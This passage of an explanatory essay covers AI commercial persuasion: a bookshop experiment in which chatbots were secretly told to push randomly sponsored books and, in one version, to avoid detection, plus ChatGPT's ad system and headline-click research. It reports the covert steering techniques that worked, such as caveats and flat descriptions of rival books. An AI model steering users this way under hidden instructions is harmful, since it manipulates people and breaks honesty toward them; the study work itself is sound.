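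Companies that supply models can also restrict what customers train them to do. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales task.

A shop could penalise false claims by checking each pitch against the product listing, much as the Old Bailey checker used the list of evidence. Unfair pressure is harder to penalise, because a seller can take advantage of a particular customer by saying something true, and checking the listing wouldn't reveal that.

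## The chatbot bookshop: steering buyers in conversation

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this kind of pressure on real people by building an online bookshop with chatbots. The chatbots more than doubled the share of readers who picked a promoted book, and they seldom said anything demonstrably false.

### Five versions of one shop

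The 2,012 participants were American e-book readers. Each chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles priced between $2.99 and $10. All the titles came from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s, so the catalogue held few bad books.

Suppose a reader asks the chatbot for fiction about the Second World War. The chatbot searches the catalogue and gets the five closest matches. The software has randomly marked one of them as sponsored. The five books appear in a row that the reader can swipe through, and she clicks on the one she wants.

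Because the software picked the sponsored books at random, they were on average no better than the others and no closer to what readers had asked for. Readers who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. The researchers also decided who saw which version of the shop, which avoids a problem with ad tests on Facebook, where the platform picks the audience.

About 400 people used each version:

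- **Search.** An ordinary search page put two sponsored books at the top of every ten results, without saying so.
- **Chat with placement.** The chatbot showed the sponsored book first but used the catalogue's own descriptions.
- **Chat told to persuade.** The chatbot wrote its own descriptions. Its instructions were to push readers strongly toward the sponsored book and never to reveal this.
- **The same with labels.** Readers got a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside each of them.
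- **Chat told to avoid detection.** The instructions were to persuade subtly enough that nobody would notice, and to make all the descriptions similar in length.

Each chat ran on one of five models, three American (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). After choosing a book, participants could swap it for $1. They also said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the shop had favoured.

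| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Kept the book | Kept it after learning of the promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| The same with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| Chat told to avoid detection | 40.7% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

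Moving from search to chat alone raised the share of readers who picked a sponsored book by only 4.4 percentage points, which chance could explain. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34 points, which means the instruction led about one reader in three to pick a sponsored book instead of something else.

The five models produced broadly similar results. When the models were instructed to persuade, the share of readers who chose a sponsored book ranged from 47.6 percent for GPT-5.2 to 67.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Only about 80 people used each model in each version, and none of the differences between models were statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

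Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scores zero, and these people account for most of the low scores. Only 22.3 percent of readers noticed any bias in the chatbot that was told to persuade, but 80 percent of the books those readers named were sponsored. When the chatbot also had to avoid detection, 14.6 percent reported bias, hardly more than the 11.7 percent in the search version, where people did little better than chance at naming the promoted books.

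### Why the labels did so little

Salvi and colleagues expected the labels and the warning to protect readers, but the share choosing a sponsored book fell by only 5.7 points. The 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the labels may have had a modest effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. The comparison is also uncertain because the researchers ran the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February, with different groups of people. Still, people chose sponsored books twice as often with the labelled chatbot as with the chatbot that only placed those books first, so most of the persuasive effect remained despite the labels.

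One reason may be that a label marks a single book, while much of the steering happened in the descriptions of the other four. A reader who sees "Sponsored" learns that somebody may have paid for the praise, but not that the chatbot has been talking down the alternatives. The chatbot behaved much the same when the labels were on, except that it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

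The detection figure for this version is hard to interpret. Only 39.9 percent of readers said they had noticed bias, although all of them had received the warning. It is unlikely that all the others missed the labels. Some probably knew that the chatbot was promoting certain books but didn't think of this as bias, or thought the recommendation was good anyway. The same may be true of some people in the unlabelled versions, who could have taken an enthusiastic recommendation for good service.

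*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of personalised ads in chatbot replies. People often failed to notice undisclosed ads, and disclosure made them trust the chatbot less. A shop that wants returning customers might therefore dislike labels even if they reduced that day's sales only slightly.

Salvi and colleagues suggest stronger remedies, such as separating recommendations from commercial aims (for example, by keeping ads apart from answers), having outsiders audit a chatbot's instructions, and restricting the techniques it may use.

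### How the chatbots steered

To find out what the chatbots had done, the researchers read a sample of conversations and listed eleven techniques, six that make a book sound better and five that make it sound worse. Three language models then labelled every description in the 1,207 conversations that involved persuasion, and a technique counted as present only if all three agreed. On a sample of 75 descriptions, these labels closely matched those of two human coders, though agreement was lowest among both the people and the models on which descriptions were unusually flat.

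The chatbot told to persuade praised nearly every sponsored book in glowing terms and seldom praised the others that way. It also tended to tell readers that the sponsored book suited their tastes, that it was popular, and that critics admired it, though nobody could check the claim about critics from the catalogue. Demonstrably false claims were only 3 points more common for sponsored books than for other books.

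The chatbot gave rival books caveats, such as a remark that a novel was slow or "not for everyone", or a bare description like "A collection of cosmic horror short stories". Such sentences can be entirely true. On average, it wrote 67 more words about sponsored books than about their rivals.

The researchers then asked which techniques went with success. For each conversation and each technique k, they calculated Δₖ, the difference between how often the chatbot used the technique on sponsored books and how often it used it on rivals, counted so that a positive number always favours the sponsored book. They fitted the equation

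chance of choosing a sponsored book = baseline + Σ βₖ × Δₖ,

where βₖ measures how strongly each technique goes with success, and the baseline depends on the model and the version of the shop. For caveats, β is 20.9 points. If a chatbot adds caveats to three of four rivals and none to the sponsored book, Δ is 0.75, and the reader is about 16 points more likely to choose the sponsored book than if the chatbot had treated all five alike.

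Only three techniques had a clear association with success. The middle columns give the average difference in the sponsored book's favour.

| Technique | Told to persuade | Told to avoid detection | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveats about rivals | 55 points | 38 points | 20.9 points |
| Flat descriptions of rivals | 42 points | 8 points | 18.9 points |
| Claims that the sponsored book suits the reader | 65 points | 33 points | 11.8 points |

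Criticizing rival books predicted buyers' choices better than praising the sponsored book. Praise may still have influenced buyers, but the chatbots praised almost every sponsored book, so there were hardly any conversations without praise for comparison.

### What kind of explanation this is

The chatbot that had to avoid detection sold 20.5 points less than the one that was only told to persuade. Differences in the eleven techniques accounted for 57 percent of that gap. Adding measures of writing style, such as length and how confident the language sounded, raised the share accounted for to over 90 percent.

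That figure has a 95 percent interval of 48 to 163 percent, and no single feature was clearly associated with success once all of them were in the equation together. The chatbot that had to avoid detection was also told to keep its descriptions similar in length, so it could no longer give the rivals a single dull line each. The calculation mostly reflects how that instruction, and the instruction to be subtle, changed the text. It also covers only the gap between two ways of persuading. Salvi and colleagues did not calculate how much of the 34 points that persuasion added over placement came from these features.

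The link between techniques and choices is an association that may not be causal, because the chatbots decided when to use each technique. Suppose a reader asks for a novel about codebreakers, and the sponsored book is the only one of the five on offer that fits. Even an honest bookseller would say that this book suits her and that the other four aren't quite what she asked for. She would probably have chosen it anyway, but in the data her choice counts as a success for caveats and claims of fit. To measure the effect of caveats, researchers would have to tell a chatbot to use them with randomly chosen readers and omit them with the rest.

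The study describes a strategy of giving the promoted book a full, personal recommendation and its rivals faint praise or a caveat. It doesn't explain the computation inside the models or why a particular reader chose her book. The researchers also fitted the equation to the same conversations they used to judge it, so they have yet to show that it works on new ones. But a shopper could use the description, for instance by asking the chatbot to make the best case for each of the other four books, while an advertiser on Facebook has no comparable description to use.

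It was possible to describe how the chatbots sold partly because they used familiar techniques. These techniques were also visible in the text, so anyone with the transcripts could count them. The coders' list would not have included a technique they didn't recognise.

### Buyers who stood by their choice

People steered by the chatbots were no more likely to give up their book for the dollar, which suggests they hadn't been talked into books they didn't want. Between 30.3 and 38.7 percent kept their book in every version, and the differences could be chance. Readers were also no less confident that the book suited them. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots produced real conviction.

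The finding is evidence against the idea that these readers were cheated in any ordinary sense, and the test was large enough to rule out a big drop in the share who kept their book. The 95 percent interval for the difference between the chatbot told to persuade and search runs from 4.7 percentage points lower to 13.8 points higher.

But buyers may have stood by their choices because little was at stake. All five books were well-rated matches for the reader's request, so being steered from one to another did little harm. About two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book that sold for $7.40 on average, so many of them can't have cared much which book they had picked. Steering somebody toward an overpriced loan or an unsuitable insurance policy would do more damage, and we can't tell from the bookshop whether buyers would stand by those choices too.

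The researchers then explained the experiment to everyone, said which books had been sponsored, and offered the dollar again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in all three versions with persuasion, compared with an insignificant 1.2 points in the search version. Because most people had already taken the money, the drop was larger as a share of those who still had their book. Of the roughly 152 people who had kept a book recommended by the chatbot told to persuade, 26 now gave it up, or about one in six. People who had seen the labels changed their minds just as often, which suggests that they had learned less from the labels than from the full explanation.

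So most readers were content with a choice that a hidden instruction had influenced. The keep rates are some comfort to anyone who objects to manipulation because it leads to bad purchases. They are less reassuring to anyone who thinks people should be able to weigh the reasons for a choice, because the chatbot had written the descriptions to produce a particular answer.

### From e-books to other shopping

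The participants were choosing one inexpensive product, which they expected to get free, in a single session of about 11 minutes. They had agreed not to look the books up elsewhere. People spending their own money on a laptop would probably read some reviews first. A shop's regular customers might learn to distrust its chatbot or come to rely on it more. Real advertisers could do better than random sponsorship by promoting products to the people most likely to want them.

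The experiment did not test the one-sided descriptions on an ordinary web page. It therefore shows what an instruction to persuade can do, but not how much the conversation itself contributed.

Unlike AdLlama, these chatbots didn't learn from the customers they served. Each received a page or two of instructions and relied on what it had learned about selling from its general training. Any company could write such instructions in an afternoon. A chatbot trained on its own sales might do even better and find techniques that are harder to name than caveats and faint praise.

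### Language models against human persuaders

The experiment had no human bookseller, so it can't show whether one would have done as well. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combines seven studies that compared models with people, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, which is negligible and could easily be due to chance.

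The studies' results varied considerably, and the average combines very different tests. Of the 12 comparisons, seven used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old when the analysis appeared. The topics included politics, health and quiz questions, but none of the studies involved choosing a product. The average is therefore a poor guide to a recent chatbot in a shop, though it summarizes the early research fairly.

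In a test against professional fundraisers, by contrast, an AI model persuaded people to give more. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each held text conversations with members of the public, who could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the model gave 21.3 pence more.

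The money was real but never more than a pound, and the canvassers had to persuade people by typing. The researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later and found no detectable effect from either group of persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues also say that experienced salespeople, whom they did not test, might do better.

Their experiments on political opinions suggest that the advantage comes from writing more, faster. The model beat champion debaters while writing 294 words per message almost instantly, compared with the debaters' 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the model to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had had eight hours of coaching. The donation experiment had no slowed-down version, so the same explanation is plausible there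 but untested.

The bookshop results partly fit this pattern. The chatbots wrote more about the books they were promoting, and the version that had to even out its descriptions sold less. But a reader choosing among five books responds to how they compare, so saying less about four of them may work as well as saying more about the fifth.

### Does it help to know the customer?

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, an earlier study by a team that included Salvi and Horta Ribeiro, notes that critics of targeted messages doubt that groups respond differently to the same message. If the same shoe ad works best on everyone, a shop gains nothing by writing ten versions. This doubt challenges the common assumption that a chatbot's main advantage is that it can suit its words to each person.

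Some experiments support tailoring. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues had ChatGPT write messages to match people's psychological profiles, much as Matz's earlier Facebook ads had matched personality. Across four studies with 1,788 people, the matched messages were more influential than unpersonalised ones.

Later results are mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, a 2026 study of donation appeals, personalised messages raised more than generic ones in the second experiment but not in the first. Falsely personalised messages did worse than either kind, so a bad guess about the customer can be worse than no guess. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites large studies in which targeting added little to a strong general message.

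Meguellati and colleagues compared ads made by language models with ads made by human experts. When the ads were tailored to a personality trait, people chose the model's ads 51.1 percent of the time, which is no real difference. When the ads used general appeals, such as to authority or to what other people do, people chose the model's 59.1 percent of the time. The second experiment used pictures as well as text, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that a model can outdo human copywriters without knowing anything about the reader.

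Most of these tests tailor messages to a profile, such as a personality type or an age group. The bookshop chatbots didn't need one, because readers told them what they liked. If a reader said she had enjoyed a dark thriller, for example, the chatbot would use that to explain why the sponsored book was right for her. The software had already picked that book at random from the five, whereas a good bookseller would have used her taste to decide which book to recommend.

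## Ads in ChatGPT: a system that writes its own targeting

The bookshop's chatbots answered questions and promoted books in the same messages. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says it keeps the two separate. When someone asks ChatGPT for help with a holiday, one model writes the answer, and a separate advertising system decides whether to put an ad below it. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* says that ads will always be labeled and will not influence the answers.

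Search engine advertisers usually choose keywords, and their ads can appear when somebody types a matching search. People tell ChatGPT what they want over a conversation, so OpenAI uses a language model to turn the conversation into search queries. Advertisers can suggest where their ads belong, but they don't write or see these queries.

### From a Yosemite trip to hiking shoes

Suppose a man asks ChatGPT to plan two days in Yosemite National Park and then asks about a shoe brand's new products, without connecting the two. A language model called the orchestrator searches the conversation for signs that he may want to buy something. It may then write the query "shoes appropriate for hiking trip". The example comes from a post of 21 October 2026 by two OpenAI engineers, Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam, which Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT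 Ads* summarises.

The ad system searches its stock of ads with such queries. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the system also turns the context of the conversation into embeddings, as Meta's models do with people and ads, and uses them to find close matches without comparing every ad. It filters and scores the results, and the best candidates enter an auction. Often nothing fits and the man sees no ad, which the engineers call "an ordinary, successful outcome".

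Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for OpenAI's ads, gave more detail to the trade publication AdExchanger. If the man said in an earlier chat that he had booked a room, the system shouldn't offer him a hotel, provided his settings let it use past chats. The shoe ad could also appear outside the conversation about Yosemite. If the shoes go on sale a few days later, he might see the ad while ChatGPT is helping him with a work email. He may be glad of the discount, but to work out why the ad appeared there, he would have to remember what he asked days earlier.

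OpenAI trains the orchestrator to assess whether an ad would be useful to the user before assessing its value to the advertiser. For example, a traveller who plans to drive his own car shouldn't see an ad for a rental car. Awan didn't tell AdExchanger how the company measures usefulness, but he said that predictions of clicks and conversions help the system find ads, so part of it has the same objectives as Meta's.

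The auction is close to a second-price auction, in which the winner pays about the minimum needed to beat the runner-up. A shop that values a click at $3 can therefore bid $3. If a rival with an equally relevant ad bids $2, the shop pays about $2. Bidding less would only have risked losing the click. As at Meta, a more relevant ad can beat a higher bid. In Awan's example, a small company that makes shoes for people whose feet differ in size might beat a brand with a much bigger budget.

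Some early ads matched the conversation only superficially. Buchodi's *How ChatGPT serves ads. Here's the full attribution loop* analyses data sent to the phones of consenting participants, apparently during OpenAI's pilot. One account received six different ads in six conversations. A conversation about basketball play-offs brought an ad from the ticket seller Gametime, but one about visiting the Great Wall and the Forbidden City brought an offer to deliver Chinese food. Buchodi found no evidence either way on whether earlier conversations influenced the choice of ads.

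OpenAI says it shows no ads in sensitive conversations, such as those about politics or a user's health. ChatGPT receives millions of requests a minute, too many for people to check, so OpenAI trains models to apply its written rules. These models have to distinguish a woman discussing her own depression, who should see no ads, from a student reading about mental illness, who may see some. If 1 percent of a million requests are sensitive and the models miss 1 percent of those, ads could appear in 100 sensitive conversations every minute.

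### A billion dollars a year

OpenAI announced its American test of ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads hit 100M in six weeks*. The ads appeared below answers in the free version and in Go, a low-priced subscription. Digiday's *ChatGPT enters the ad game* reported a starting price of about $60 per thousand impressions, similar to the price of premium television ads, and a minimum commitment of $200,000 for some advertisers.

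OpenAI opened the system to smaller American businesses in May. Its *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) announced a self-service Ads Manager and the option to pay by the click. The company was aiming for $2.5 billion in ad revenue that year and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026).

On 31 August OpenAI reported that ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. Meta's ads earn $1 billion in about a day and a half. OpenAI's rate was still a fast start for a product less than seven months old, but it was far too low to reach the target of $2.5 billion for the year. Even if OpenAI had earned at the August rate since February, it would have needed almost six times that rate for the rest of the year. By October the ads had spread to 89 countries, and OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) put ChatGPT's audience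 at 1.2 billion people a week.

It is hard to tell how many sales these ads cause. OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT ads* mentions an online shop that took in three dollars in sales for every dollar it spent on ads over 28 days. That figure doesn't show how many of the buyers would have come anyway. Another company said more than 80 percent of the visitors its ads brought from ChatGPT were new customers, which makes it less likely that the company was paying to reach its regulars. But a new customer may have chosen the company because ChatGPT recommended it in its answer, and then clicked the ad below because it was the nearest link.

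### Ads that OpenAI's models write

An advertiser can leave most of the work of creating a ChatGPT campaign to OpenAI. Marketing Brew's *OpenAI looks to streamline ChatGPT ad campaign creation with redesigned onboarding experience* describes a tool that needs only a business's web address to start. A model analyses what the business sells and to whom, suggests which kinds of conversation suit its ads, and produces an ad with text and images. The business can edit the ad before setting a bid. OpenAI says all this can take less than a minute.

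The tools can also translate an ad and adapt its message to the conversation, according to Resident's *OpenAI Is Turning ChatGPT Ads Into Conversations* (2026). A shop's ad for sturdy shoes might mention trails to the man going to Yosemite and long shifts to a nurse. OpenAI's models could then have written both the query and the matching ad.

Digiday's *OpenAI moves to automate ad creative* reported in June that OpenAI's terms make the advertiser responsible for checking that generated ads are accurate and comply with the rules. That is reasonable when a shop approves one text in advance, but less so as the number of versions grows, because a shop can't correct a false claim it hasn't seen. Advertisers who used AdLlama had to select a text before the ad ran. A tool that adapts ads on its own would remove that step unless the advertiser still had to approve each version.

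### A salesperson behind the ad

On 16 September OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* a test of Sponsored Agents. Someone who clicks on an ad for a dining table, for example, can start a conversation with a chatbot sponsored by the shop. She can ask whether the table will fit in her room, how many people it seats or how to look after the finish, and then follow a link to buy it. OpenAI labels this conversation and keeps it separate from the one where she saw the ad.

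The shop decides what information the agent works from, such as its product list or help pages. This keeps answers accurate, according to AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future*, which covers an industry conference where Colleen Coulter, who leads global ad solutions at OpenAI, presented the format. Using this information should reduce inventions like the silicone watch case, but even with a good product list, an agent can still praise the table too warmly or leave out that it scratches easily.

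A Sponsored Agent is more like the bookshop's persuasive chatbots than an ordinary ChatGPT ad is, and those chatbots sold far more than placement did. Its label may protect buyers better, because it covers the whole conversation instead of single books, and most people know what to expect from a shop's own salesperson. The bookshop experiment didn't test labels on whole conversations, so it can't show how much this one would help.

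### What advertisers and users can see

OpenAI tells advertisers how often an ad appeared, how many clicks and conversions it got, and how much it cost. Advertisers can write "context hints" about where an ad would be relevant, but OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that these are not exact-match keywords. Hints can't exclude a subject, but some advertisers can use a separate list of phrases to avoid.

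Vijaye Raji, OpenAI's chief technology officer for applications, told the magazine Adweek that advertisers could not expect to see users' messages or the intent the system infers from them. For example, a shoe shop can find out that it got 400 clicks and 12 sales, but not whether the buyers were training for a marathon or had sore feet. It therefore learns little that would help it sell shoes elsewhere.

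Researchers would also struggle to repeat the audit by Ali and colleagues on ChatGPT, because OpenAI's standard measures don't include viewers' age or gender. If the orchestrator tended to write queries about lumber jobs for men and about cashier jobs for women, an employer couldn't easily notice.

An "About this ad" panel shows users why they saw an ad and what data its advertiser gets. Users can turn off personalisation, which stops the system from using their past chats to choose ads. In the European Economic Area and Switzerland, OpenAI launched its ads without personalisation.

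OpenAI sees both the conversation and much of what the user does after clicking an ad. Buchodi found that ad links opened inside the ChatGPT app and carried a code, which OpenAI's tracking software on the shop's website saved for 30 days. The software then reported to OpenAI which products the visitor looked at. OpenAI can therefore connect a conversation about sore feet with a pair of shoes the user viewed later, while the shop sees only that the visitor came from an ad.

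### The case for keeping the queries secret

A good reason not to show the queries to advertisers is that they can reveal private information. "Shoes appropriate for hiking trip" reveals little, but a query such as "small flat after separation" would reveal more. If a letting agency received that query along with a click, and the visitor then filled in a form with her name, the agency would know about her separation, even if she had told only ChatGPT.

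Keeping the queries secret hides something close to an explanation of why an ad was shown. Meta's ranking models work with numbers throughout, whereas OpenAI's system writes a phrase in English. The system uses that phrase to find the ad, so it isn't a justification composed afterwards. The explanation is still incomplete, because the query doesn't show why the orchestrator wrote about shoes rather than tents, or why one brand's shoes beat another's.

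Google tells advertisers more. For searches through its AI features, its reports include a search term that Google calls "the best approximation of the user's intent". An advertiser can use this term to spot an obvious mismatch but can't compare it with what the person typed. OpenAI could do something similar and report only queries that many users had in common. It has said it may offer more measurements in future if they protect privacy.

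Privacy doesn't justify hiding the query from the user, because it came from the user's own conversation. If the panel showed the exact query and the date of the chat it came from, the man with the work email would know why he was seeing hiking shoes. He could also see when the query didn't match what he meant.

Withholding queries leaves some privacy questions open. Around the start of September, OpenAI began letting advertisers upload email addresses and phone numbers to reach particular people. Totals protect people only in large groups, because the total for a list of one person describes that person. According to Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers that its ads are for the* good of humanity, OpenAI has talked about guardrails against narrow targeting. How well they work matters more now that advertisers can upload their own lists.

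StackAdapt also offers to show further ads, on websites and streaming television, to people who have already seen one in ChatGPT. Rijo (2026), in *StackAdapt lets advertisers retarget ChatGPT ad viewers on CTV and display*, notes that OpenAI says advertisers receive only aggregate data, and that it is unexplained how the service matches viewers. An intermediary could match them without giving the advertiser any names. But a person who saw an ad in a private conversation may still be surprised to see ads for the same brand on her television.

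### Could ads change the answers?

An ad could affect an answer directly if the model writing the answer had information about the ad. OpenAI's design is supposed to prevent this. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model for the advertising side, where a delay or failure doesn't hold up ChatGPT's reply. Buchodi's data fit this account, since the ads arrived as separate items in the stream that carried the answer. But the data cover only what reached the phone, and the answering model could have had information that was never sent there.

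Training is a less direct route. If OpenAI rewarded ChatGPT for conversations that earned ad revenue, the model might learn to bring up subjects that attract advertisers, even if it never processed an ad. OpenAI says it optimises answers for helpfulness, and Awan says the company isn't using ads to keep people on ChatGPT longer. Neither AdExchanger nor Search Engine Journal reports any sign that either statement is false.

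Outsiders have no good way to check whether advertising affects ChatGPT's answers. They could ask the same questions hundreds of times on accounts with and without ads and count how often the answers mention advertisers. A large gap would be a reason for suspicion, though it could also arise because paying and non-paying users may get different models. No gap would prove little, because a change in training could affect both kinds of account. A convincing check would require access to OpenAI's training objectives and to the information its answering model receives.

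### Whether the promises will last

OpenAI has five principles for its ads: they should serve its mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, leave answers independent, keep conversations private and give users control, and the company should put users' trust and experience before revenue. Benji Shomair, its vice-president of monetisation, ranks user trust first, value to the user second and value to the advertiser third, according to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. He believes that value to the advertiser will follow from the other two, and says OpenAI has refused some requests from its advertising partners.

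Andrew Frank, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, is less confident that these aims fit together. He told Digiday, in *OpenAI looks beyond a single ad format*, that user trust and advertiser value are often incompatible in a system that gives advice. They fit together when an ad helps a niche shoemaker reach a customer with unusual feet. An ad for a high-interest loan shown to somebody short of money is a harder case, because she may well click and the lender may pay a lot for that click. Clicks are also much easier to measure than trust, and OpenAI would lose money in such a case by keeping to its order of priorities.

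Digiday's other objection is that earlier platforms made promises too. Facebook settled with the US Federal Trade Commission over its privacy promises in 2011. A quiz app later collected data on up to 87 million people and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and in 2019 the commission sought a $5 billion penalty. OpenAI faces similar pressure, though this history doesn't show that it will do the same. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* cites a report that OpenAI projects $115 billion in capital spending by 2029, and the company has set an ad revenue target a hundred times what it was earning in August.

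Samantha Jacobson, OpenAI's vice-president of monetisation partnerships, replied in October that the company would protect trust even if that reduced revenue. She also argued that "knowing who the person is, I think matters less" than knowing what the person is trying to do. If so, OpenAI would have less use for the detailed profiles that got earlier platforms into trouble. But about a month earlier, OpenAI had begun accepting advertisers' customer lists, which let advertisers choose people by who they are. Coulter said these lists add "an entirely new layer of relevance".

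Anthropic, which makes the rival assistant Claude, ridiculed the idea in its Super Bowl commercials. In one, a man asks a trainer how to get visible stomach muscles, and the trainer starts selling him insoles that will make him look taller. Shomair replied that the joke misrepresents ChatGPT, where the ads are separate from the answers. That is a fair response to the commercial, but a weaker one to worries about training or data. Anthropic also stood to gain users, and Claude's daily downloads rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February.

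Keeping ads apart from advice will be harder when the assistant does the shopping, because a label beside an ad would be little use to a buyer whose assistant had already processed the ad and placed the order. OpenAI has given every ChatGPT Plus subscriber access to "dots", an assistant that can act without a request and, in the United States, buy things. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant* reports that OpenAI doesn't use information from a person's dot to target ads, but hasn't ruled out putting ads in the assistant later. Debra Aho Williamson, an analyst at Sonata Insights, expects companies to start aiming ads at AI agents in 2027 or later. She wants OpenAI to disclose the incentives behind any such ads it sells.

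## Headline tests: can a model's knowledge of what persuades be put into words?

OpenAI and Meta don't share their records or models, so outsiders can't try to describe what those systems have learned. Upworthy, an American news site famous for headlines that people found hard not to click, left a public record that makes such an attempt possible. In an early example from *When curiosity gaps backfire*, a video drew 17 million views after the founders replaced its plain caption with "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got".

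Upworthy tested several combinations of headline and picture for each article and usually published the winner. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released the results of 32,487 of these tests, run from January 2013 to April 2015, in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. The tests included 538 million showings and 8.2 million clicks. Upworthy's software assigned the versions to visitors at random, so the tests avoid the problem with ad tests on Facebook, where the platform may show each version to a different kind of person.

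The random assignment probably failed for part of that time. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) warn in *Author Correction* that 7,004 tests, or 22 percent, may have been affected, because the website seems to have served one version at a time. Dean Eckles and Garrett Johnson, who had earlier criticised the study of Facebook ads matched to personality, alerted them to the problem. The two prediction studies below exclude those tests.

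The archive has no sales data. Each version got only about 54 clicks on average, so some of the recorded winners were probably not the better headline. AdLlama's training data probably has the same problem.

### How often a model picks the winner

In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) trained language models on headline tests from before October 2014 and had them pick the winners of 2,892 later tests. The two headlines in each pair were for the same article and appeared with the same picture. They kept only pairs whose click-through rates clearly differed, which makes the task easier than judging any two headlines.

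| Method | Winners picked correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Statistical model using words and two-word phrases | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked which got the higher click-through rate | 72.1% |
| Statistical model using embeddings | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the clicks | 87.4% |

Qwen3-8B did little better than a coin toss until it trained on clicks. A version with 0.6 billion parameters, about a thirteenth of the size, reached 83.2 percent after the same training and beat Opus 5.5 easily. In one pair, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" got more than four times the click-through rate of "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" Opus and the untrained Qwen model both chose the Batman headline. (Jung and An picked this example from the pairs that both had got wrong.)

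Jung and An work for a company, Sigmine, and nobody else has reported repeating their test yet. They didn't ask any people to pick the winners, so the models' scores can't be compared with a human score. Upworthy's editors tested about five versions of each article, which suggests that they didn't trust themselves to choose the best one without a test.

### Turning click records into sentences

In *Words that work*, Batista and Ross used language models, machine learning and psychology experiments to produce hypotheses about what makes people click. They checked some of these against 1,600 headline tests they had held back and more than 5,000 social media posts. Headlines about the positive side of human behaviour, for example, got fewer clicks.

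*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called HypotheSAEs, which starts instead from a model's embedding of each headline, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. A statistical model can use these numbers to predict clicks, but, as with Meta's embeddings, the individual numbers aren't labelled. The method has three steps.

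1. **Find features.** A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites an embedding as a list of features, sets all but the few strongest to zero, and tries to rebuild the embedding from those. Training makes the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version as small as possible. The larger of the two autoencoders for headlines has 256 features but may use only 8 for any one headline. Because it has so few to work with, each feature tends to represent something that recurs as a unit, such as a question to the reader. This step uses no clicks at all.
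2. **Select those that predict clicks.** For each pair, the researchers subtract one headline's features from the other's and fit a regression that predicts the winner. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of them to exactly zero. The researchers adjust the penalty until 20 features remain.
3. **Name them.** GPT-4o receives ten headlines that activate a feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and proposes a concept found in the first group but missing from the second. It makes three attempts. A smaller model checks each proposed label on 200 headlines, and the most accurate label becomes the hypothesis.

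Movva and colleagues tested the 20 sentences on about 4,400 new pairs. When all 20 were considered together, 15 still predicted clicks after a correction for the number of tests. The table lists six of those 15.

| What the headline does | Difference in how often it wins |
|---|---|
| Mentions photographs or images | +26 points |
| Mentions discomfort or embarrassment | +16 points |
| Mentions being surprised, shocked or unprepared | +16 points |
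| Asks the reader a question | −12 points |
| Mentions environmental problems | −15 points |
| Mentions efforts that help a community | −16 points |

A label can miss what its feature responds to, so Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can matter. Take the share of headlines activating the feature that fit the label, and the share of headlines fitting the label that activate the feature. Let m be the smaller of the two. Then

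difference between the label's effect and the feature's effect ≤ (1 − m) / q,

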